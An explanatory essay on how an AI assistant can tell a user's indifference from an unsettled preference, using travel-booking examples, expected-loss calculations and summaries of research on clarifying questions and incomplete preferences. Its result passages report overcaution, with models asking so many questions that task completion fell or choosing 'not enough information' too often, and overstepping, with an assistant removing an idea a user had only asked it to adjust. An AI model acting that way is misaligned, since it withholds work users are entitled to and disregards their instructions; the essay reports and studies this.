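An assistant that can't tell whether a user is indifferent or hasn't settled her preference can estimate how likely each is, take the step with the best expected outcome, and revise its estimate when she replies. It can skip this when one action would suit her whichever preference she settled on.

### Starting estimates

An assistant that has served many travellers can begin with what they did.

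| What past users did | Likeliest state of a new user |
|---|---|
| nearly all chose the same option | settled, and easy to guess |
| chose differently, but each kept to her own choice | settled, and hard to guess |
| took whichever option came first on the list | indifferent |
| compared the options for days or switched after booking | unsettled |

An assistant needs to see several choices by each person to tell whether people are indifferent to a detail or have different preferences about it, because both can produce the same totals. Passengers may split evenly between window and aisle seats, and hotel guests may split evenly between rooms 214 and 215. But most passengers would choose the same kind of seat again, while a guest would take either room.

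High stakes make indifference less likely, because options that differ in something people value are seldom exactly equal. But an assistant can't tell from the stakes whether a preference is settled. The 6 a.m. flight and the choice of city both matter to the traveller, but she has made up her mind only about the flight. How often a person has faced a choice is a better guide. Someone who flies every month has probably worked out where she likes to sit, whereas few people give enough wedding toasts to know what kind they prefer.

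Whether she can reverse a decision says little about her state and matters only for the cost of a mistake.

An assistant should give the user's own record more weight than other people's. Even if most hotel guests never think about lifts, a guest who uses a wheelchair may need one.

### What a question is worth

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question as the improvement the assistant can expect from hearing the answer:

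value of asking = expected worth of the best result given the answer − expected worth of the best result without it

Suppose a passenger has a settled preference between two seats. The one she prefers is worth 10 to her and the other 5, but the assistant has no idea which is which. If it chooses without asking, she gets 7.5 on average. If it asks, it can book the seat worth 10, so the question is worth 2.5, minus the effort of answering it. For a guest choosing between two identical rooms, either room is worth 10 whether or not the assistant asks, so the question is worth nothing.

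A question can also be useless when the user cares a great deal about the detail. If a traveller torn between two cities names one just to give an answer, her reply doesn't help the assistant predict which trip she would be happier with. The question does help if it makes her think the choice through, which is more likely when she already knows both cities.

It is less likely when her preference is unformed. *DISCOVERLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The assistant writes one in a neutral, formal tone, and she feels that it isn't right but can't say why. She suggests a "unique tone", but when the assistant asks what type, she isn't sure. She then finds a highly emotional draft too much and a toned-down one too distant, and she learns more from these two drafts than from the question. She realises only after several more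 turns that she wants an essay that reveals something personal but keeps its emotions in check.

A user's reaction to a draft is evidence of whether her preference about a detail is settled, unformed or absent. A user with a settled preference can usually say what is wrong with the draft. An indifferent user accepts it. A user with an unformed preference may also accept it, or may say "not quite" without being able to explain why. Her reaction to two samples that differ in only one detail is more informative, because the assistant knows what she is comparing.

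### A worked example

The following costs are illustrative. A higher number is worse for the user.

| Step | Indifferent | Settled but unsaid | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick an option | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| ask a question | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| show two samples | 2 | 2 | 3 |

When the assistant picks, an indifferent user loses nothing. A user with a settled preference loses 5 on average, because the assistant often picks the wrong option. An unsettled user loses 6, because she also misses the chance to work out what she wants. Any user who is asked a question loses 1 by reading and answering it. If the user's preference is unsettled, the question fails and the assistant still has to choose for her, so she loses another 6. Two samples take longer to look at than a question, and an unsettled user needs a little longer still to think about them.

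Suppose the assistant now faces three details of the weekend away, with equally illustrative chances that she is indifferent, settled or unsettled.

| Detail | Indifferent | Settled | Unsettled | Pick | Ask | Show samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one of two similar rooms | 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.02 | **0.52** | 1.12 | 2.02 |
| a flight at 9 or at 11 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.1 | **1.6** | 2.1 |
| Lisbon or Barcelona | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 | **2.6** |

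Picking the room for her has an expected loss of 0.08 × 5 + 0.02 × 6 = 0.52. The assistant should pick the room, ask about the flight and show her samples of the two trips.

An unsettled preference adds 6 to the penalty for either picking or asking, so on these numbers an assistant limited to those two steps gains nothing from knowing how likely she is to be undecided. Asking is better than picking once the chance that her preference is settled exceeds one in five. The chance that it is unsettled matters if the assistant can also show samples. Showing samples is better than asking once that chance exceeds one in five, and better than picking once the chances of a settled and an unsettled preference add up to more than two in five.

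Free cancellation changes what the assistant should do about the flight. If it halves the loss from a wrong choice, to 2.5 for a settled user and 3 for an unsettled one, the expected loss is 1.05 from picking and 1.3 from asking. The assistant should therefore book a flight and tell her that she can change it.

### Updating on "I don't mind"

Suppose the assistant asks about the city anyway, and the traveller says "I don't mind". To use her answer, the assistant needs to know how often people in each state would give it. Say that the chances are 0.8 if she is indifferent, 0.1 if she has a settled preference and 0.3 if her preference is unsettled. Multiplying each by its starting estimate gives:

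indifferent: 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16

settled: 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02

unsettled: 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18

The total is 0.36, so the probability that her preference is unsettled has fallen only from 0.6 to 0.18/0.36 = 0.5, while the probability that she is indifferent has risen to about 0.44. An indifferent user is far more likely than an unsettled one to say "I don't mind", but an unsettled preference was three times as likely as indifference to begin with. The average loss from picking a city would now be 3.28, compared with 4 for a second question and 2.5 for two samples, so the assistant should still show her the samples.

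This conclusion depends heavily on the 0.3, which is a guess. If only one unsettled user in ten would say "I don't mind", the probability that she is unsettled falls to a quarter. Picking then has an expected loss of 1.92, compared with 2.25 for showing samples, so the assistant should pick for her. A company could estimate the figure by offering a random sample of users who say "I don't mind" a second look at the options and counting how many turn out to care.

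Suppose the assistant shows her a weekend in each city, with the price, the hotel and a plan for Saturday, and she replies with several questions about both. If the chances of that reply are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 for the three states, the probability that she is unsettled rises from 0.5 to about 0.86. The assistant can help her compare the trips and leave the booking until later. The samples can also change her state, as a question can, so the assistant should keep revising its estimate.

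### Training assistants to ask about what matters

Getting a detail wrong was equally bad in all three rows of the example, but some details matter more than others. Pranav M R and colleagues imagine a user who wants a picture of a family having breakfast. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the wood of the table probably matters more than the food.

They represent this with *importance weights*. A language model splits a long description of a photograph into separate details and gives each one a weight between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no check, such as whether the car is red. The worth of a result is then

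sum of the weights of the details it gets right / sum of all the weights

The researchers hid up to 15 details of each description, favouring the important ones, and trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to recover them by questioning a simulated user. The training reward counted every hidden detail equally. Weighting them by importance would have changed little, since both scoring methods ranked every set of results in the same order. When the simulated user answered one question per hidden detail, the trained model recovered 78% of the details and the untrained model 28%. Without questions, both recovered about 14%, so training had improved the model's questions rather than its guesses.

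The improvement carried over to people in a study with 76 participants, who each had to get the assistant to reproduce a photograph and could stop answering questions at any time. They answered an average of 2.8 questions per picture with the trained model and 4.9 with the untrained one, and the trained model's pictures moved closer to the original. Its questions were about 21 words longer, but participants finished a picture in an average of 440 seconds, compared with 534 for the untrained model.

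A weight of zero describes a detail the user is indifferent to. An unsettled preference is harder to represent, because the detail would have a high weight but no correct answer to check. The participants could look at the photograph throughout, so they always had an answer. Pranav M R and colleagues acknowledge that real users may change their preferences or accept some variation, and say that both possibilities need further experiments.

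Other methods train a model to ask when a request is ambiguous and answer when it is clear. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) give a model a bonus for asking about an ambiguous request, and an equal penalty for answering an ambiguous request without asking or for asking about a clear one. In their example, a user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward, and the table has figures for 2018 and 2019. On questions of this kind, the trained model asked in 87% of the ambiguous cases and 26% of the clear ones. The user in the example presumably knows which year she means. A traveller torn between cities also makes an ambiguous request, so this training would reward the assistant for asking which city she wants, whether or not she could say.

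Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, add a third possibility, which is to look something up. Their agent imagines several interpretations of the user's goal and works out what it would do under each. It then measures how much the interpretations disagree, using entropy:

disagreement = entropy of the averaged action probabilities − average entropy under each interpretation

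If the disagreement is high, the agent asks the user. If it is low but the agent is still unsure what to do, it checks the facts. Otherwise it acts. Suppose the agent imagines one traveller who puts savings first and would go to Lisbon, and another who puts architecture first and would go to Barcelona. Averaging the two gives each city a 50% chance, which is an entropy of one bit. The entropy under each interpretation is zero. The difference, one bit, is the disagreement, so the agent asks.

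If two rooms are identical, every interpretation of the goal gives each room a 50% chance. The disagreement is zero, but the agent is still unsure, so the rule may make it look up facts about the rooms when it should just take one, though it won't bother the user. Like Wang's ensemble of reward models, the rule can't distinguish a torn traveller from one who has already decided on Barcelona but hasn't said so.

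### A simulated user who discovers what she wants

Kim and colleagues trained assistants on simulated users who can't say at first what they want. Each user has a tree of aims that runs from vague to specific. In one example, the user wants a poem with an animal in it. Below "an animal" is "a pet", and below that are "a cat" and "indoors". She can discover an aim only after discovering the one above it, and she can ask only for aims she has discovered. If she knows that she wants a pet but hasn't yet discovered that she wants a cat, the most she can say is "maybe another type of pet?"

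A language model plays the user and updates her state after each reply from the assistant. She discovers the next aim in the tree if the reply contains it or asks about it directly. The question "would you like a cat?" counts because it works as a very short sample, but "what type of pet?" doesn't. A near miss adds to a running score, because people also find out what they want by seeing what they don't want. When the score passes a randomly chosen threshold, the aim moves up one stage, from undiscovered to emerging or from emerging to discovered. She can hint at an emerging aim but not state it.

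Kim and colleagues built the trees from finished stories, articles and drawings. One language model listed everything that a work would satisfy, made the list vaguer in several steps and arranged the results in a tree. At each turn of a conversation, the assistant's reward was

number of aims the user discovered in this turn − a penalty between 0 and 1 for a long reply

so a long reply that uncovered one aim never scored worse than a short one that uncovered none.

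The researchers trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on 500 works of each kind. They had the models generate several replies at each turn, ranked the replies by reward, and trained the models to imitate the best ones and to prefer better replies to worse ones. They then trained Qwen further on the simulator, using the reward directly. Qwen's results on 100 new stories, with five turns per conversation, were as follows.

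| Version of Qwen3-8B | Aims discovered | Aims satisfied | Length (thousands of tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| untrained | 35.2% | 30.4% | 3.41 |
| with instructions to help users discover their aims | 39.0% | 30.8% | 3.01 |
| fully trained | 45.2% | 33.7% | 2.05 |

The percentages leave out aims that no model reached, and the first column also leaves out those that every model reached. Even the best version satisfied only a third of the remaining aims. On drawings, the best trained Llama model discovered 52% of aims, up from 46% before training, but on articles no trained Llama model beat the untrained one. The models trained on stories also improved on some tasks they hadn't seen, including travel plans, with up to 55% of aims discovered, compared with 48% before training.

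Instructions alone helped Qwen, which offered concrete options, but hurt Llama, which mostly asked questions that the simulated users couldn't answer. Llama's share of discovered aims on drawings fell from 46% to 40%. This is weaker evidence than it looks that questions fail on unformed preferences, because the result follows partly from the design. Kim and colleagues built the simulated users so that they couldn't answer such questions.

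The most successful version of the Qwen model mixed revising a single draft with offering options or asking questions. The untrained model spent nearly all its turns revising, while the version that had only imitated good replies made the opposite mistake and often offered options or asked questions for three turns in a row. Users need drafts as well as options because a user who has settled on a pet has to see it in a poem before she can discover that she wants it indoors.

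Kim and colleagues also recruited 75 people to write a story, a poem or a personal essay with one of the three versions of Qwen. The trained version was from an earlier stage, before the practice on the simulator. Of the people who used it, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model and 72% for the one with instructions. If the three groups were the same size, the trained model got that rating from one more person than the untrained model did. The trained model's users were also more satisfied with their texts, finished sooner and gave high ratings earlier in the conversation. Some wrote that the model anticipated what they were thinking. Others found its options overwhelming, and one complained that it had removed an idea she had only asked it to adjust.

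When a user feels that an assistant anticipated her wishes, it may have uncovered them or shaped them, and the study can't tell which. The simulator allows only for the first, because Kim and colleagues assume that users discover preferences they were already disposed to have. They also assume that users never abandon a preference they have discovered. To check this, they went through all 75 conversations and found a genuine reversal in only four. That is reassuring for a writing task that took about 15 minutes, but a traveller about to spend 600 euros has more time and more reason to change her mind.

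The tree also can't represent someone who is torn. Its aims all come from one finished work, so even if a simulated traveller is vague about where she wants to go, the tree already contains either Lisbon or Barcelona. It can't represent indifference either, because it turns every feature the language model noticed in a story into something the user wants. The training therefore teaches an assistant to draw out unformed preferences, but not to recognise when the user has no preference to draw out.

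### Preferences that appear when the agent shows something

Users form some preferences when they learn about an option. *ACCORD* (2026), a test with 100 shopping tasks and 100 travel tasks, calls these "triggered" preferences. For example, a runner doesn't know that some shoes have carbon-fibre plates until the agent mentions a pair with them, and then she wants them. In the test, a simulated user reveals such a preference only if the agent brings up the specific feature. The simulated user deflects general questions, so the agent can't discover the preference by asking whether she wants anything else.

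The test includes three other kinds of preference: requirements the user hasn't mentioned, flexible preferences that leave her partly satisfied if the agent ignores them, and preferences for unavailable things, for which she has a fallback. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best of the five models tested, though the best models of late 2026 are much stronger. A model scores 1 on a kind of preference if its purchases or bookings fully satisfy every preference of that kind.

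| Kind of preference | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| unsaid requirement | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| flexible | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| unavailable, with a fallback | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| triggered | 0.23 | 0.65 |

The shop has over a million products, while a traveller has about 14 options for each booking. With so few options, an agent is more likely to mention the relevant feature. It is also more likely to book the right option for some other reason, which counts as a success even if the user never learned about the feature. The travel score of 0.65 may therefore overstate how well the model helped users form preferences.

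The researchers also told the models to consider before each step whether they had any uncertainty to raise with the user. This didn't consistently help. Llama-3.1-70B asked so many questions that the share of travel tasks it completed fell from 96% to 23%.

Flexible preferences are the closest thing to indifference in *ACCORD*. One user wants protein powder without genetically modified ingredients, and her satisfaction is 4 out of 10 if she doesn't get it. She still ranks the options, and the test has no category for details where any option would be equally good. The triggered preferences are also fixed in advance. As soon as the agent mentions the right feature, the user knows she wants it. A real runner might look at the carbon-fibre plates, then at the price, and be unable to decide.

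### What agents do now

Most assistants rarely ask about missing details. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,000 real queries to a commercial assistant and found that more than half lacked critical information, such as the budget of someone who wants a laptop recommendation. The models tested asked for the missing information in fewer than 11% of those cases, and larger models were not clearly better. *AM-Bench* (2026) also reports that assistants rarely ask for clarification when a task's constraints are unclear.

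Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. They removed information from complete queries and checked whether the agents asked about it, stated an assumption or showed no sign of noticing. The table gives the results for the vaguest queries, as ranges across three sets of questions.

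| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | No sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

When the researchers removed only the user's preferences, such as the criteria for a comparison or the format of the answer, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in at most 2% of cases and the other two models never did. Leaving out preferences also lowered scores less than leaving out the scope of the question or its technical terms. But the scores mainly reflect how well an answer covers its subject, so they don't show that users care less about their preferences. Someone who wanted a short comparison for beginners may mind not getting one more than the score suggests.

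In three of four comparisons, answer quality fell further when the agent stated an assumption than when it didn't notice a gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents mainly notice large gaps, which are also the hardest to fill by guessing.

The study doesn't separate preferences that users left unsaid from those they hadn't settled. To decide what to remove from complete queries, Wen and colleagues compared the first and last versions of queries by three junior researchers, who had rewritten them after seeing unsatisfactory answers. The last version contained something new in 176 of 203 cases. A researcher may have had a time period in mind from the start or thought of it only after seeing that the answer was too broad, but Wen and colleagues count both as omissions. In the main experiment, the complete query had stated every missing preference, so all of them were settled.

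Asking more often wouldn't help much if agents ask about the wrong things. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 tasks in a web browser. A language model played users of different ages and backgrounds, who put each task in their own words and answered the agent's questions. Of the 609 questions the agents asked, only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, 53% were about one the user had already stated, and 23% had nothing to do with any requirement. Some questions about stated requirements were still useful, because many users had asked to review the work before the agent sent or booked anything.

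Li and colleagues then made GPT-6 Astra ask at least one question per task. The average share of requirements it met for these users barely changed, going from 43% to 42%. For tasks such as booking or sending something, they also tested the original, complete instructions. With those, requiring a question lowered the share from 58% to 47%, because the simulated user answered with new constraints and the agent obeyed them. Across the main experiment, 78% of the simulated user's answers added details that weren't in the task. In one case, an agent asked which year a user meant. All four versions of the user said 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and all four attempts failed.

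This is partly a fault of the simulation, but people also come up with preferences on the spot when asked. In the worked example, asking an indifferent user carried a penalty of 1, for the trouble of answering. If she says "morning, I suppose" and the assistant then rules out a cheaper afternoon flight she would have liked just as much, the penalty should be higher than 1.

*PersonaCUABench* doesn't separate indifference from unsettled preference either. Every requirement comes from the original instruction, so each omitted one is a settled preference that the user didn't mention. The 23% of questions that matched no requirement could include some about details that don't matter to the user and others about details she would have liked help with, but the benchmark counts them all the same way.

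## Whether determinate intent is needed only for unsettled details

Tests like these compare what an assistant did with what the user wanted, so they require determinate intent, meaning a fact about what she wanted. Such a fact seems unnecessary for the two identical hotel rooms but necessary for Lisbon or Barcelona, where none exists yet. One might conclude that an assistant needs determinate intent only for details on which the user's preference is unsettled.

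### The argument step by step

1. An assistant is aligned with its user's intent if it is trying to do what she wants it to do.
2. If she is indifferent to a detail, every option in her range satisfies what she wants, so none of them has to be the one she intended.
3. If her preference about a detail is unsettled, no option is yet the one she wants, so the assistant has nothing to aim at until she settles it.
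4. Therefore, an assistant needs determinate intent only for unsettled details.

The opening premise, that an aligned assistant tries to do what its user wants, is a common definition in AI safety. It concerns the assistant's motives, not its knowledge or skill. An assistant that books a 6 a.m. flight because it mistakenly believes the traveller likes early starts is still aligned with her in this sense. An aligned assistant also tries to do what she wants when it decides whether to ask about a detail, so it considers how much the detail matters to her, how confident it is and how annoying the question would be. But the definition leaves "what she wants" unexplained, and the rest of the argument depends on that phrase.

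People can try to do something that can't be done. Explorers tried to find El Dorado, a city that never existed. Similarly, an assistant that wrongly assumes the traveller has a favourite city can sincerely try to book it. So an assistant can be aligned with a user who has no determinate intent, but it can't succeed in giving her what she wants. Once it realises that she is torn, it can't keep trying, just as an explorer who learns that El Dorado is a legend can't keep looking. It has to find something else that she wants, such as help with deciding.

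### What indifference takes for granted

Suppose the hotel has five free rooms. The traveller is indifferent among four of them and would hate the fifth, which is above the kitchen. There is no fact about which of the four she wants, and the assistant doesn't need one. But it does need it to be true that she is indifferent among those four and doesn't want the fifth. Similarly, Fara's angler wants a fish but not a poisoned minnow.

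The traveller's intent about the room is therefore determinate, because there is a fact about which rooms would satisfy her, even though there are four of them. The premise about indifference is true, but it shows only that the assistant can do without a single intended option, not that it can do without determinate intent.

The range doesn't need a sharp boundary, though. Suppose the rooms get steadily noisier towards the kitchen, with no exact noise level at which a room becomes too loud for her. The assistant can still book the quietest room, which is quiet enough wherever one draws the boundary.

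The user doesn't have to be indifferent already. The assistant can pick a towel colour for the guest who has never thought about it because, although he has no preference now, it is already true that he would say he didn't mind if asked. The assistant only needs at least one option that is definitely acceptable to the user, and there can sometimes be one even when the user's preference is unsettled.

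### Actions that suit every completion

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, give an exact criterion for when an assistant can act despite a missing preference:

R = ⋂ Γ(p, f, C), taken over every completion p of P

P stands for the preferences the assistant knows, and each completion p is a full ranking consistent with them. The rule for judging results is f, and C contains the hard limits, such as a budget. Γ(p, f, C) is the set of actions that would be acceptable if p were the correct ranking. R is the overlap of all these sets, so it contains the shared actions, those acceptable under every completion.

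- If there is a shared action, the assistant should take it.
- If every completion has acceptable actions but they have none in common, it should ask about the preference that makes the difference.
- If no action meets the hard limits, information about preferences won't help, and it should propose the smallest permitted change to the limits.

In one example from Li and colleagues, four residents have to choose one of four apartments. To protect the unhappiest resident, they choose the apartment whose lowest place in anyone's ranking is highest. When all the rankings are known, apartment 1 wins because nobody ranks it lower than third, while each of the others is somebody's last choice. Li and colleagues then hide one of the first resident's comparisons.

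| What the assistant doesn't know | Best apartment | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| whether she prefers apartment 1 or 3 | 1 in both cases | choose apartment 1 |
| whether she prefers apartment 1 or 2 | whichever of the two she prefers | ask her |

Both gaps are in the same person's ranking and each concerns a single comparison, but only the gap between apartments 1 and 2 affects the decision.

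The criterion also works when the household hasn't agreed on a rule. Apartment 4 has both the lowest total of ranks and the most first places, so the assistant can choose it if those are the only two rules under consideration. If the household might also decide to protect its unhappiest member, which would select apartment 1, then no apartment is selected by all three rules. Two of the three still select apartment 4, but nobody has agreed that a majority of rules should decide. For the same reason, an assistant shouldn't book Lisbon just because three of five acceptable weightings of savings and architecture put it first.

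The criterion is less useful when a single person is choosing among finished results. If one trip is best under every completion of the traveller's preferences, she already ranks it at least as high as every other trip, so she isn't torn about where to go. If she is torn between Lisbon and Barcelona, neither is best under every completion, and the premise that no option is yet the one she wants is correct about the city.

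The assistant still has something to aim at before she chooses a city. If both flights leave the same airport at nine, it can book the taxi. It can also find someone to feed the cat and, if the airlines allow it, hold both fares until Friday. These are all shared actions, because she would want them done whichever city she chose.

The result also depends on what counts as acceptable. In their preference tasks, Li and colleagues generally accept only the best actions under the given rule. The traveller may accept less than the best. In the earlier model, she hadn't decided what weight between 0.3 and 0.7 to give savings. Lisbon and Barcelona were each worth between 3 and 7 points, depending on the weight, and Valencia was always worth 4.

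| Standard for an acceptable trip | Cities that meet it on every weighting |
|---|---|
| the best of the three | none |
| worth at least 4 points | Valencia |
| worth at least 3 points | all three |

By the middle standard, the assistant should book Valencia, the one city she wouldn't put first on any weighting. Minimising her greatest possible regret would give the same result, since Valencia is at most 3 points worse than the best city, while Lisbon and Barcelona could each be 4 points worse. Li and colleagues note that their criterion differs from minimising regret in this way, which can select a compromise that isn't the best. An assistant needs to know which standard the traveller has in mind. If she only wants to get away for a weekend, any of the three cities may do, even though she is torn about which is best.

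### How well models recognise a shared action

Li and colleagues tested language models on 4,320 tasks about choosing apartments, scheduling meetings, dividing up objects and matching two groups of people. The tasks came in pairs that shared the same possible obstacle, either a missing preference, an unspecified rule or a set of hard limits. In one task the model could act at once, and in the other it had to ask a question or propose a change to the limits.

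OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chose the right kind of step in 92.6% of tasks and got both tasks right in 85.6% of pairs. It made 303 of its 321 errors in tasks where it could already have acted, and Claude Sonnet 5 made 468 of its 551 errors in such tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked or proposed a change in 11.3% of the tasks where it should have acted, and did neither in 5.5% of the tasks where one of these was necessary.

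However, most of GPT-6 Astra's errors were unrelated to missing preferences. Each cell in the table gives the number of errors the model made out of 720 tasks.

| Possible obstacle | Errors when it could act | Errors when it had to ask or propose a change |
|---|---|---|
| a missing preference | 49 | 16 |
| an unspecified rule | 123 | 2 |
| hard limits | 131 | 0 |

Claude Sonnet 5 made a typical mistake when scheduling a meeting. It asked one participant which of two times she preferred, even though a third time would have been among the best options whatever her answer.

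The models' decisions also depended on the instructions. Li and colleagues built another set of pairs whose two tasks matched in superficial respects, including which comparison was missing. GPT-6 Astra got both tasks right in only 44% of the pairs with a missing preference, but this rose to 98% when the researchers spelled out what each kind of reply should contain. In the main set of tasks, models did best overall when they also had to give evidence, such as the best action under each completion. Developers could easily adopt this by having an assistant write down what it would do under each completion and check whether the answers agree.

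These results may differ from the finding that assistants rarely ask about missing details because Li and colleagues pointed out the gap in their prompts and listed asking as a possible reply. Someone who wants a laptop recommendation doesn't announce that she has left out her budget. Hosseini and colleagues similarly found that models filled gaps silently when not prompted about them, but that some chose "not enough information" too often when it was a listed option. Models seem to overreact to a missing detail when it is pointed out and to overlook it otherwise.

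The prompts also specify that an unknown order means missing information, not a tie. Each resident therefore has a settled preference and could report it if asked. If the first resident were torn between apartments 1 and 3, the assistant should still choose apartment 1, which is best however she settles. If she were torn between apartments 1 and 2, asking her would not be enough, because she would have no answer. The criterion shows when an assistant can act without determinate intent, but not what it should do when no single action is best however the user settles and the user can't answer.

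### When the assistant may pick

Perhaps an assistant doesn't need an option that is best under every completion. Bradley's *Pick the sugar* discusses a weaker principle, accepted by many people, that an option is permissible if the person prefers no other option to it. Lisbon and Barcelona both pass this test, so the assistant could pick one as freely as it picks a room.

The principle is too permissive even for a weekend away. It would let the assistant book Valencia because the traveller doesn't prefer either of the other cities to it, even though she wouldn't rank it first under any weighting.

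It is open to dispute whether tossing a coin between Lisbon and Barcelona is better than booking Valencia, the compromise. The toss might seem better, since it is worth 5 points on average on every weighting. But Lederman proposes a principle called *negative dominance*, which implies that a person shouldn't prefer a gamble to a sure thing unless she prefers at least one of the gamble's outcomes to it. The traveller prefers neither Lisbon nor Barcelona to Valencia, so by this principle she shouldn't prefer the toss. Lederman proves that, for preferences with enough gaps and given some other plausible assumptions, negative dominance conflicts with a standard axiom about gambles called independence.

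The principle also permits the assistant to pick when the stakes are high. Suppose a user's father is leaving hospital on Monday, and she asks her assistant to arrange his care. She is torn between a care home near her and carers in his own house. She prefers neither, so the principle lets the assistant pick one. Few people would accept that, since a mistake could do him serious harm and she would have to answer for the decision.

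Wang thinks picking is fine for a weekend in Lisbon or Barcelona but often unfitting in a grave choice. Chang, Wang reports, would object to a coin toss even for the weekend. Chang thinks a machine facing a hard choice should stop and wait for human input. Wang replies that this isn't always possible. A self-driving car may face many such choices on one journey, and handing each of them to the driver would be dangerous. A booking assistant can usually wait, so Chang's advice suits it better, but following it for every restaurant and museum would make the assistant useless.

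Besides picking or waiting for a human, Wang considers a third possibility, that the AI agent *resolves* the choice by deliberating until it has a preference. He argues that current agents can't do this because they can't revise their own objectives as freely as people do. This limitation matters less for an assistant acting on someone's behalf, because if it deliberated and came to prefer Barcelona, the preference would be its own and the traveller would still be torn.

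The traveller and the daughter have the same gap in their preferences, so the gap can't explain why picking is acceptable in one case but not in the other. Part of the explanation is the size of the possible harm, and part is that each of them also has a preference about who should decide. The traveller may be glad if the assistant picks a city and continues, while the daughter almost certainly wants to make the decision about her father herself. A user can be torn between two options but clear about whether she wants someone else to choose, and the assistant can then follow that preference by either picking or leaving the decision to her.

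The daughter may also have a shared action available. A week of temporary care would keep her father safe and leave both options open.

### Swaps that lose money

Even when picking is acceptable, an assistant has to be more careful with unsettled details than with those the user is indifferent about. If the traveller can change her booking for free, two swaps to which she doesn't object can leave her with the same trip for 20 euros more:

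Lisbon at 500 → Barcelona at 620 → Lisbon at 520

If both prices keep rising and only the difference between them matters to her, the assistant can keep swapping. It exchanges Lisbon at 520 for Barcelona at 640, then that for Lisbon at 540, and so on until Barcelona reaches her limit of 900 euros. After one last swap she has Lisbon at 800. She has lost 300 euros without ever preferring the trip she gave up to the one she received.

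*There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on whether advanced AI systems must have complete preferences, credits Chang with suggesting this kind of example in 1997. Johan Gustafsson later discussed it in his book *Money-Pump Arguments*.

Swaps between truly equal options can't do this as long as her preferences are transitive. If the assistant exchanged room 214 for room 215 at the same price and then proposed going back to room 214 for 5 euros more, she would object.

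*There are no coherence theorems* replies that an agent can refuse any option that is worse than one it has already turned down. If the assistant has given up Lisbon at 500 euros for Barcelona, it can keep Barcelona or return to Lisbon for 500 or less, but it can't take Lisbon at 520. Refusing Lisbon at 520 doesn't go against the traveller's preferences, because she doesn't prefer it to Barcelona.

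The argument for this rule assumes that the agent knows in advance which swaps will be available, but an assistant that tracks fares doesn't know this. Suppose it has swapped Lisbon at 500 for Barcelona at 620. The Barcelona hotel then cancels, and the cheapest replacement raises the price of the trip to 850. The traveller now clearly prefers Lisbon at 520, but the rule forbids switching to it because the assistant once turned down Lisbon at 500. The assistant should make an exception when the option it switched to is no longer available.

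*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, an article from a 2023 research programme on AI alignment, proves a more general result. The agent picks a still-acceptable plan that wasn't worse than any other plan available at an earlier stage. Under the article's assumptions, such an agent never follows a plan that it could foresee would leave it worse off, even under uncertainty.

One worry is that an agent with such a memory gradually stops having incomplete preferences. After giving up Lisbon at 500 euros, the assistant behaves as if Barcelona at 620 were better than Lisbon at 520. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* compares this to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it still picked the hay arbitrarily. The article also proves that some options stay unranked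 however many choices the agent faces. A commenter on the article objects that the rule merely makes the agent complete its preferences at the start instead of gradually. Either way, the assistant mustn't treat its own refusal of Lisbon at 520 as evidence that the traveller likes Barcelona.

Bradley considers a puzzle in which the loss comes from two choices instead of two swaps. One box holds tickets for a safari, and another holds tickets for a scuba-diving holiday. On Monday, a person puts 50 dollars in one of the boxes, and on Tuesday she takes one box. She can't compare the holidays, and adding 50 dollars to either one isn't enough to change that. If she puts the money in the safari box and then takes the scuba box, she has wasted 50 dollars, because she could have had the scuba holiday and the money.

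Three plausible claims conflict here: that preferences can be incomplete, that she may take any option to which she prefers no other, and that she may not take the box without the money. Bradley rejects the second. Others object to letting her past actions affect what she may choose now. If a stranger offered her a scuba holiday or a safari with 50 dollars, she could take either, and the philosopher Adam Elga finds it problematic that what she may choose should depend on what she did on Monday when the offer is the same.

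That objection has less force when an assistant acts for someone else. The traveller will judge the assistant by the total it spent, and she definitely prefers paying 500 euros for Lisbon to paying 520. An assistant that ignored the earlier fare would disregard a preference she already has.

The puzzle also shows why the order of steps can matter in practice. Suppose the assistant has a 50-euro voucher that it can use for a hotel in Lisbon or Barcelona but can't move afterwards. If it uses the voucher in Lisbon and the traveller then decides on Barcelona, she loses 50 euros, so it should wait until she has chosen a city. If the choice is between two identical rooms, it can apply the voucher to either one straight away, since she will then want the room with the discount.

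### The objection that nobody has a coherent intent

Some writers on AI safety doubt that it makes sense to align an AI system with anyone's intent, because neither people nor organisations have a single, consistent intent. Instructions in ordinary language are ambiguous. If a system asks for clarification, the answer contains new ambiguities, and the system has to decide for itself when to stop asking. Instructions also conflict, as when someone asks for a short summary that leaves out nothing important.

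These critics argue that a system could handle all this well only by working out what people would want after thorough reflection, and that it would then be following their deeper values rather than their intent. They say a system that did less would eventually resolve a conflict in a way people would reject. Some defenders of following intent reply that they mean only short-term intent, which amounts to following instructions as the person meant them. That gives the system nothing to follow where the person hasn't formed an intention.

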